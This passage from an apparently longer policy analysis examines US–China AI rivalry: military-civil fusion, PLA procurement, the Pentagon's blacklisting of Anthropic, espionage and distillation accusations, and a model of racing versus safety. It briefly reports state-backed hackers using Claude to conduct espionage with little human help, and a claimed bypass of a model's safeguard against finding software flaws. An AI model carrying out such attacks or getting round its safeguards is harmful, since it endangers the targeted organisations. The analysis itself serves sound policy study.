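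The reasoning in both countries is that if a firm works with the military, its research must serve a state plan. This conclusion requires four things to be true. The firm must have contact with the military, for instance through a contract. The government must be able to make the firm obey. It must use that power to direct the firm's research; buying products the firm already sells is not enough. And the firm and the state must both want to use AGI to gain dominance, which is what the rival fears.

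Contact is easy to prove, and people tend to stop once they have proved it. Suppose an analyst is certain of the contact and thinks each of the other three steps is 70% likely if the one before it holds. The chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the conclusion is probably false even though each step seemed likely.

### What Beijing can make a company do

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of sharing technology, people and resources between civilian and military bodies. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces it to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged military factories to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present term in 2007. Under Xi Jinping, the civilian sector mostly helps the military instead, and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is supposed to draw on civilian technology and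 let civilian firms compete for its contracts. Officials have used the term less in public in recent years, although their goals have not changed.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep what they learn secret. Huawei's lawyers argued that Chinese law did not oblige the company to spy for the state. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied in 2019 that the law's wording mattered little because no Chinese court would stop the security services if they went beyond it.

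The Party also has a presence inside companies. A private firm with at least three Party members is supposed to have a Party organization. In state-owned companies the Party committee has a say in major decisions, while in many private ones it mostly recruits members and runs study sessions. The state also sometimes buys small stakes that carry special rights. In 2021 a fund linked to the internet regulator took 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and the right to name one of its three directors. Such stakes seem to concern online content more than research.

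Beijing has plenty of control over private firms when it wants to use it. In November 2020, after Jack Ma had publicly criticized financial regulators, the regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. There is less evidence that Beijing directs frontier research. The closest example is the recent push for leading labs to adapt their models to Chinese chips, which would make sense for a government worried about American sanctions, whether or not it had a plan for AGI.

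### Who sells AI to the Chinese army

McFaul and colleagues, at Georgetown's CSET, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. "AI-related" is a broad category that includes drones, translation software, logistics and virtual reality. At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organizations, and the researchers looked closely at the 338 that won two or more. Of these, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions, but the contracts were small.

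| Type of supplier | Known value of contracts | Share of that value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,340 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,438 |

Americans can cite the 764 contracts as evidence that private firms arm the PLA, or the money as evidence that the old state arms makers still dominate. McFaul and colleagues accept both points. Eleven of the fifteen most frequent winners were state-owned companies or research institutions tied to the defense sector. Private firms still won 61% of the contracts where they were listed as bidders, close to the 63% for state-owned firms, although the notices list only the three most competitive bids.

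The drone company Sichuan Tengden may be evidence that military-civil fusion works. A former state aircraft designer started it in 2016, and two provincial-level governments invested in it. It sold a complete military drone to the PLA's Rocket Force, which used the drone for missions around Japan and Taiwan. This is one of the first known cases of a firm outside the state sector supplying a whole weapons system. However, state-owned companies are still largely protected from competition for major weapons, and it is unclear whether the policy brought in the new suppliers, because China's private technology sector was growing fast anyway.

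CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* finds that the PLA's requests for bids are strikingly explicit about sensitive capabilities, including tools for generating deepfakes, and suggests that the PLA writes them this way to reach commercial vendors outside the traditional defense industry. The PLA would have less need to advertise if it could simply order any company to help. But the public notices leave out classified work, so it may still give such orders in secret.

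The study contains less information about the labs that worry Washington most. Among private companies, iFlytek Digital won the most contracts, with 20, followed by companies that analyze satellite data and make drones. iFlytek sold its shares in iFlytek Digital in 2021, but to a group whose ultimate beneficiaries were iFlytek executives, so "no reported state ownership" doesn't necessarily mean "independent". Only five of the 338 suppliers are based in Zhejiang, the home province of Alibaba and DeepSeek. But the contract notices end in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese language models famous.

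The last premise, a shared aim, looks doubtful for some of the suppliers. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, which won five PLA contracts, employs Zeng Yi, who wants to slow AI down to make it safe. Tsinghua University won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones, and a center there holds regular talks on AI with the Brookings Institution. If the American government cut off every institution with a PLA contract, it would cut off some of the people most willing to talk about limits.

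Sam Bresnick, who co-wrote the study, told The Wall Street Journal that the wide range of technologies involved shows that Washington has limited ability to constrain China's military modernization. He added, in a passage quoted in CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, that there was "a lot of momentum toward the sledgehammer approach because it's easy".

### The charges against DeepSeek and Alibaba

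Since 2021, Congress has required the Pentagon to publish a list of Chinese military companies. A company that makes no weapons can still qualify as a contributor to military-civil fusion, which the law defines to include some firms that have received state help with research. Being listed is therefore better evidence that a company has had contact with the state than that the state directs it. The Pentagon added Tencent in January 2025, and the company called its inclusion a mistake.

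In October 2025 the deputy defense secretary told Congress that Alibaba belonged on the list as well. The next month the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba had helped the PLA with operations against American targets. Alibaba called the allegations "complete nonsense" and denied that it was a military company or part of military-civil fusion. The intelligence behind the memo is secret, so outsiders have little to judge the allegations by except the two parties' interests. Alibaba stood to lose business, so it would have denied them whether or not they were true.

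An unnamed American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and probably would again. The official said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in PLA procurement records. DeepSeek did not respond.

Those mentions are weak evidence about the company, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and anyone can install its models on military computers without its permission. 100 Trust, a private integrator from Taiyuan, has won some of the PLA's largest contracts for that kind of work. Researchers linked to the PLA had earlier built a military chatbot on Meta's Llama, another model with public weights, and nobody concluded that Meta was working for Beijing. The official's other claim, that DeepSeek knowingly helped, would matter much more, but the procurement records cannot establish it.

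### What Beijing can see in American labs

A Chinese analyst looking for contact between American labs and the military would quickly find it. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Their combined ceiling of $800 million is more than the $535.5 million total for all the PLA notices in CSET's data that state a value. That total understates the PLA's purchases because it excludes classified ones, but Chinese readers can still reasonably make the comparison.

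US AI firms also have personal ties to the government. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and in June 2025 the US Army swore in executives from OpenAI, Meta and Palantir as reserve officers. Two months later the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. Americans would surely treat similar news from China as proof of military-civil fusion.

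Closer contact can also show how little of a plan there is. For *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior American security leaders about how AI would change the balance of power. None was confident that they could predict the change or that they knew the best course of action. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, described decision-makers as torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers. Pruet and colleagues want labs to give governments better technical information, but a suspicious Chinese reader could see that as a company offering its services to the state.

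Chinese writers disagree about who is in charge of American AI. Lu Chuanying treats the government and the labs as a single planner, while Zhang Zhipeng thinks Washington depends on the companies. Some of Anthropic's Chinese critics attribute its proposals to commercial interests, and others to politics. A firm can want both profit and American primacy, but writers who pick whichever explanation makes a statement look worse will learn little about the relationship between American labs and the government.

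### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic loosened its rules for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it. Anthropic refused a day before the deadline.

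President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) quotes Hegseth as rejecting "the ideological whims of Big Tech". He also ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) notes that the government normally reserves this authority for foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, so Anthropic's refusal did not leave the military without AI.

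Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so the case went to two courts. In March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the designation, calling it "contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious". The Pentagon could still choose other suppliers, according to Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. In August Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports her observation that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

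A week later, Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael announced that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation.

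Meanwhile, the military was using Claude in a war with Iran. The United States and Israel attacked on February 28, the day after Hegseth's announcement, when Anthropic had up to six months to hand over its work. Newsweek reported in November that Claude was running inside Maven, the Palantir system that helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Graylin cites reports that planners used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model about 20 months old, because newer ones had not passed certification. In June, The Next Web reported that Amodei said a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

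This is about as much contact as a lab can have with a military, but it is poor evidence that the lab's research served a state plan. The model was an old commercial product, the company was in open conflict with its customer, and the company's head did not know how the customer had used the model. These facts would do little to reassure a Chinese officer planning against American targeting, who would care more about Claude's usefulness in a war than about Anthropic's reasons for building it.

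### An export order and an accord

In June the administration showed it could also take a private company's models off the market. Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model, on June 9. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a license before exporting either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners everywhere, including those who worked for Anthropic. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

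According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick explained in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The government also believed that someone could bypass the safeguard that kept Fable 5 from finding software flaws. Anthropic replied that the bypass method found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. A person close to the company said officials had tested and approved the model before its release. The Commerce Department had never used this power, and specialists doubted that it applied, because customers use such models remotely and nobody exports them in the ordinary sense.

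DW reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look actively for security risks and deal with them. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes how OpenAI, under official pressure that month, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organizations the government had vetted. In August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for the most capable models but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

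American control over labs therefore looks stronger than it did in 2025, and less tied to clear rules. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that Trump prefers to govern through broad executive discretion and to bypass ordinary procedures. A Chinese analyst could fairly conclude that Washington can stop a model from being sold, but not that it decides what the labs build next. Officials may have approved Fable 5 before its release, but they forced it off the market three days later, which would be unlikely if they were steering Anthropic's research.

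The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the document most likely to mislead a foreign reader. Trump signed it on September 29 with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Amodei signed four days after his company lost in the appeals court. "Super Intelligence" would normally be translated into Chinese as "superintelligence", so the Accord could look like a pact between the president and the heads of leading AI companies about superintelligence. The text is only two pages long and deals with corporate safety controls.

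*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of oversight: companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they stay within intended limits, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing problems. The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. Reuters reported that the White House said in December the companies had agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month. These commitments don't require military research or building AGI, but they may have looked unfriendly from Beijing because Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that week.

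### Whether the rival notices a quarrel

A public fight between a company and its government is good evidence that the two wanted different things, at least on the point in dispute. The outcome shows how much control the government has. Observers who already believe in a state plan can easily remember the control and forget the disagreement. Americans remember the halted Ant listing as proof that the Party rules Chinese business, but it was also proof that one of China's most prominent businessmen had publicly disagreed with his regulators.

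Chinese officials noticed the American debate over military AI. In March 2026, soon after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, Jiang Bin, a Chinese defense ministry spokesman, warned that unrestricted military use of AI could bring about the world of *The Terminator*. In the remarks that news agencies quoted, he focused on what the American military wanted to do, and an American company's refusal to help did not seem to reassure him. His reaction is understandable, since one lab's refusal slows a military down only if the other labs refuse too, and the Pentagon found another supplier the same night it blacklisted Anthropic.

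The two systems still differ in ways that matter for the inference.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Helping intelligence agencies | A general duty on every organization | Orders under particular laws, some of which companies can contest in a secret court |
| Suing the security establishment | No leading AI lab is known to have tried | Anthropic won in one court and lost in another |
| Reporting on disputes | Censors can remove it | Newspapers printed the demands, and judges published their reasons |
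| Refusing military work | A firm can choose not to bid, but open defiance would be dangerous | Legal, though Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business |

Even Chinese companies have challenged the Pentagon in American courts with some success, though it is hard to imagine them bringing such a case against the PLA. In 2021 a judge suspended Xiaomi's designation as a Chinese military company, and the Pentagon then dropped it. The drone maker DJI lost a similar case in 2025, though the judge rejected much of the Pentagon's evidence.

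These differences also affect what each side can learn about the other. If a Chinese lab quietly turned down the PLA, foreigners would probably never hear of it, so the lack of a known Chinese counterpart to Anthropic is weak evidence that Chinese labs are willing partners. Chinese analysts have better evidence about American labs, because they can read in the court opinions, including the dissent, that the government had to threaten a leading lab to get what it wanted.

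Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the ruling stands and other labs decide that refusing is too damaging, a Chinese analyst who assumes that American labs do what the Pentagon wants will be wrong less often.

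## How espionage against AI labs hardens each side's fears

Governments learn about foreign labs partly by spying. When an AI espionage case becomes public, people in both countries tend to treat four acts as the same, though they suggest quite different things about a rival's aims.

| Act | What it would show about intent |
|---|---|
| Spying to learn how far a rival has got | Very little, because a frightened government and an ambitious one both want to know |
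| Stealing secrets to catch up | Somebody wants the technology, but this suggests a state drive only if the state ordered the theft |
| Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs | A company wants a better model for less money and is willing, for now, to follow the leader |
| Hacking other targets with a rival's model | Almost nothing about AGI, because the hackers only need a good tool |

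Only the first act is likely to calm anyone. An American spy who found a Chinese lab short of chips and busy serving customers would reassure Washington. Both governments surely look for such information, but the best-known AI cases all involve the other three acts.

### Linwei Ding and Google's chip secrets

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's custom AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training large models. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an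 AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury deliberated for three hours and convicted him on all 14 counts, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported. An FBI official said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government" and called this the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

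That conviction lasted about seven months. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. Miller's (2026) *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* reports that Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing.

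The case for a link to Beijing rested partly on Ding's application to a government talent program in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach the international level in computing power. But he applied in late 2023, months after he had copied the files to his account, and founders who want public money often promise to serve national goals. Ding was also clumsy, and a government with a crash program could presumably have found someone more skilled. Still, only thieves who get caught end up in court, so his clumsiness is weak evidence about any others.

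In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup investor. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, wrote that Ding had apparently stolen the technology to benefit Chinese firms. But China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), based on a Voice of America report in Chinese, opened with his conviction for economic espionage, which the judge had overturned two months earlier. The article also said that he took "super intelligent trade secrets", because Washington now calls all AI "Super Intelligence". A reader could easily conclude that a Chinese spy had stolen superintelligence from Google.

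### The hackers who used Claude

In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it considered Chinese and state-sponsored had used its Claude model for espionage. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, put the number of targets at around 30, including technology companies and government agencies. Claude did much of the work with little human help. China rejected the accusation, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). Murray found that some respected experts took the report as a warning of what was coming, while others had questions about it.

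Even if Anthropic was right about everything, the state hackers were using Claude, not stealing it. They may have chosen an American model because they had nothing as good at home, which would not suggest a secret Chinese lead. They may also have had other reasons, such as making the attack harder to trace to China.

Anthropic later found a Russian-speaking spy, criminals and a hacktivist working in much the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) concludes that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable clue to who is behind it. The report also calls the 2025 campaign only "suspected" state-sponsored, which is more cautious than Anthropic's original description.

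Chinese officials could learn something more worrying from these disclosures, which is that Anthropic can see a good deal of what its users do and passes some of it to the American authorities. Anthropic also argues that AI companies can see threats that governments cannot. This is close to what Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, has said he fears.

### The distillation accusations

Distillation is a standard way to make a small, cheap model behave like a larger one, and American labs regularly distill their own models. Anthropic objects to other companies secretly distilling Claude, which it does not sell in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax and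 about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

The White House took up the complaint in April. In June Anthropic told lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. By September the company had accused seven Chinese labs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists figures for five of them. The figures cover very different periods, so daily averages are easier to compare.

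| Lab | Exchanges with Claude (at least) | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is a twelfth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate is about half of Alibaba's. The DeepSeek total is also 80 times what Anthropic had reported in February, so either DeepSeek was copying much more or Anthropic had become much better at detecting the copying.

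These figures don't show how much the copying improved the Chinese models, and it is hard to be sure who was behind each request. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a gray market that sells access to American models at 70% to 90% below the official price. Its customers include professors, students and hobbyists, and some resellers sell records of customers' conversations to Chinese labs. Anthropic found that some of the accounts it linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic competes with these labs and wants tighter chip controls, so it stands to gain from the accusations, but it also has the best view of the evidence.

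On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which they called "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these firms develop AI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that the agencies described Beijing's role carefully. They wrote that the campaigns had gone ahead "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered them.

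If the agencies are right, their advisory should have made a sudden Chinese breakthrough seem less likely, because a company that depends on copying Claude will find it hard to get far ahead of it. The agencies also wrote that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost left out the cost of data obtained by distillation. If so, some of what alarmed Americans about DeepSeek in January 2025 was American work. White House official Michael Kratsios had argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

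But the agencies presented the copying as a threat because it was narrowing the gap and could strengthen China's military. The same day, the news site Breitbart quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". The agencies' view has some merit, since a lab that saves money by copying can spend it on original research. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to help design new models. Still, the evidence better supports Martin Chorzempa's view of Chinese labs as fast followers than the idea of a plan to reach AGI first.

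The accusations also give analysts reason to doubt some tests of Chinese models. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot answered some customers' requests with Claude instead of Kimi. An American who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service might therefore have been testing Claude instead. CAISI avoided that risk with DeepSeek's V4 Pro by running the model on its own chips.

### Beijing's answer

China has denied the distillation charges each time. Its embassy called the April accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. After the September advisory, the Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used it as an excuse to suppress Chinese companies. In the Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) added that the American agencies had provided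 no evidence. The agencies did list which American models each firm targeted, but outsiders can't check this without the companies' records.

On July 27, Beijing made the same charge against American firms, saying they were distilling Chinese models, and accused Washington of "AI hegemonism," according to The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates as Beijing accuses Washington* (2026). Ten days later, the China Daily editorial *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) pointed to a new American framework that exempted Chinese open-weight models from government safety tests. It interpreted the exemption as permission for American companies to "use, fine-tune and distill" those models, and as an admission that the models had become too important to ignore.

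Americans do build on Chinese models, and nearly 200 US startups have asked Washington not to cut off access to them. But the comparison is weaker than China Daily suggests, because DeepSeek released R1 under a license that allows distillation, while Anthropic's terms forbid it. A Chinese reader might reply that the United States withholds both its chips and its models, leaving others few acceptable ways to learn from them. The editorial also complains that in American politics, "allegations against China need not be substantiated to shape public perceptions". The FBI's description of Ding is a fair example, although an American judge corrected it.

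China also accuses the United States of hacking. When DeepSeek reported large attacks on its service in January 2025, Chinese state media said they came from internet addresses in the United States, though that does not show who was behind them. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the National Security Agency of hacking the center that keeps China's official time. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden had revealed in 2014 that the agency broke into the network of Huawei, a Chinese technology company, partly to look for ties to the Chinese military. That spying was meant to find out what a rival was doing, but China took it as proof of American hostility.

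### Why exposure hardens opinion

Richards Heuer warned CIA analysts that vivid, concrete and personal information affects people more than dry information of greater value. A named engineer copying secret files is more vivid than a lab spending the year serving customers. Claims about who is behind the spying also usually come from a prosecutor, a minister or a well-known company, so most people reasonably assume someone has checked them.

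Officials also have strong reasons to publish findings of wrongdoing and hide reassuring ones. Prosecutors have to present their evidence in court, and sanctions work only if people know about them. But an agency with a source inside a Chinese lab will not announce that the lab is harmless, because doing so could expose the source.

Suppose an agency receives 20 reports a year about Chinese labs, of which 18 describe ordinary business and two describe theft. If officials publish half of the reports about theft and 1% of the rest, about 85% of what the public hears will be about theft, compared with 10% of what the agency knows. The agency's analysts would be less misled, but the legislators and journalists who pressure them would not have seen the unpublished reports.

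### What the two countries did next

Labs have become more secretive. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had limited what its employees could learn about one another's projects and had moved some of its technology to computers with no internet connection. OpenAI reportedly sped up these changes after DeepSeek's release because it suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models. Google DeepMind had reportedly begun to delay some research papers by six months, though mainly to protect its commercial lead. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its latest model before release, according to a Financial Times report that Chen and Li cite.

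Restrictions on people have grown too. American companies reportedly began screening employees and job applicants more closely in 2024 because of fears about Chinese spying. In May 2025 the State Department said it would "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students in critical fields, although President Trump later said 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome.

The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials were advising the country's leading AI founders and researchers not to visit the United States. The officials feared the travelers might give away secrets or that American authorities would detain them as bargaining chips. DeepSeek reportedly held some employees' passports.

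Not every accusation led to punishment. To avoid escalation, the Trump administration decided in June 2026 not to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist. But the dispute over distillation has become tied to the one over chips. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which describes distillation as a way to offset tighter limits on chips. Anthropic calls distillation a further reason for the limits. Each side can therefore cite the other's policy to justify its own, although distillation is so cheap that Chinese labs would probably do some of it even if they had plenty of chips.

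### How secrecy causes misreading

Many of these precautions make sense, but together they remove evidence that could have reassured a rival. Steve Hsu, Benjamin Todd and other visitors to China came back with a better idea of what Chinese developers wanted. A Chinese researcher who stays home can't give or receive such evidence at an American conference.

Suppose an analyst starts with a 5% chance that the rival has a crash program, and expects that 80% of such programs would make the country's leading labs stop publishing. The more often labs go quiet without a crash program, the less their silence should raise the analyst's estimate.

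| | Ordinary labs are open | Ordinary labs are guarded |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that labs go quiet without a crash program | 10% | 60% |
| Probability of a program if labs keep publishing | 1% | 3% |
| Probability of a program if labs go quiet | 30% | 7% |

In the open world, the analyst will usually see labs publishing and can almost rule out a crash program. Silence is the usual sight in the guarded world, and the analyst learns very little from it. The worst mistake would be to keep expecting labs to publish after they have become guarded. The analyst would then put the chance of a crash program at 30% when the right answer was 7%, only because the labs had gone quiet to prevent theft.

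In the September advisory, the agencies suggested that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, which could add to the confusion. Chinese academics often reach American models through the same gray market that Chinese labs use. If they got worse answers than ordinary customers, they could underestimate what American models can do.

Arnold notes in AI Frontiers that the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other's spies some leeway, and asks whether Washington and Beijing would do the same. The current trend is toward less leeway, although Chinese open-weight releases remain an important exception.

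### Whether theft makes a lead less frightening

There is a serious argument that espionage helps keep the peace. If the greatest danger is that one country pulls far ahead, anything that spreads knowledge reduces that danger. The American government would see less to gain from a sprint if it expected its secrets to leak, and the Chinese government would have less to fear from one if it expected to obtain them.

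The early nuclear age offers some evidence that discovering espionage can speed up an arms race. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave details of the bomb to Moscow. Historians generally think that spying saved Soviet scientists a year or two, which shortened the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. After Britain arrested Fuchs in February 1950, American military leaders asked for an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, partly because they feared what he had told the Soviets. President Truman agreed in March.

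People who think theft rewards racing also argue that a country that can cheaply copy the leader has less reason to accept limits, since it can stay close without paying for most of the research. The leader, in turn, has to move faster to keep the same advantage. If theft erases half of any lead, a country that wants to be six months ahead must get 12 months ahead. A company might respond by spending less, because rivals would take half of what it paid for. A government that thinks its survival depends on those six months would be more likely to spend whatever it takes.

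Distillation is also a poor protection against sudden dominance, because it works only on models that outsiders can use. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not available to the general public. Outsiders could not distill a secret superintelligence project's models either. If copying keeps Chinese labs three months behind the best public American models, and American labs keep their strongest models private for three months, the real gap is six months. If American labs instead wait nine months because they fear distillation, the real gap grows to a year, while the public gap stays at three months.

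American defenses are already having some effect. Anthropic said in October that its new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and expects to need at least 12 months if it loses all access to computing power abroad. If a narrow gap calms fears, these measures will reassure Washington but make Beijing more anxious.

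The argument that theft is stabilizing therefore seems weaker than the argument against it, at least when the theft is discovered. Stolen knowledge reassures the side that took it only until the other side notices and tightens security. Models and papers that labs publish voluntarily also narrow the gap between the two countries, and they let both governments see its size without either side feeling robbed.

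## Whether fear of a reckless rival leads to cutting corners on safety

A government that sees a rival close behind may hurry, and one argument for hurrying is based on safety. If the rival is going to build AGI carelessly, and that could be a disaster for everyone, the argument goes, then the more careful country should build it first, even if that means taking some risks. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials who fear falling behind might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control.

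Fear of a rival drove the work on the atomic bomb. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged Washington to wait for more calculations. The calculations made this look very unlikely, but some of the scientists kept worrying until the first test. The German program they were racing turned out to be far behind, and Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail. In 2015 Sam Altman reasoned similarly about Google, telling Elon Musk in an email that nobody could stop AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. They founded OpenAI that December.

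### When haste pays

Let w be a country's chance of reaching AGI first, and a the chance that its own AGI causes a disaster. Let R be the loss it expects if the rival wins, on a scale where a disaster counts as 1. The country's total expected loss is

wa + (1 − w)R

Haste raises both w and a, so it pays only if

(w_fast − w_careful)R > w_fast·a_fast − w_careful·a_careful

The left side is the benefit of making a rival victory less likely, and the right side is the extra danger from the country's own AGI. Suppose haste raises the country's chance of winning from 50% to 70% and the risk of disaster if it wins from 5% to 15%. The condition becomes 0.2R > 0.105 − 0.025, so haste is the better choice when R is above 0.4.

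R combines two fears. The rival's AGI might cause a disaster, or it might work perfectly and leave the loser at the rival's mercy. If a safe rival victory counts as a loss of 0.2 and the rival's disaster risk is r, then R = r + 0.2(1 − r), which exceeds 0.4 only if r is above 25%. The hasty country must therefore believe its rival is more than five times as dangerous as the country itself would be if it took care.

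If both countries believe this, both hurry, so neither gains a lead and each still has a 50% chance of winning. But the winner's AGI now has a 15% chance of causing a disaster instead of 5%. Hurrying also gives each country more reason to suspect the other, although at 15% both are still safer than their rivals thought.

If the true risk of disaster is 5% for a careful country and 15% for a hasty one, the expected losses for one country are as follows.

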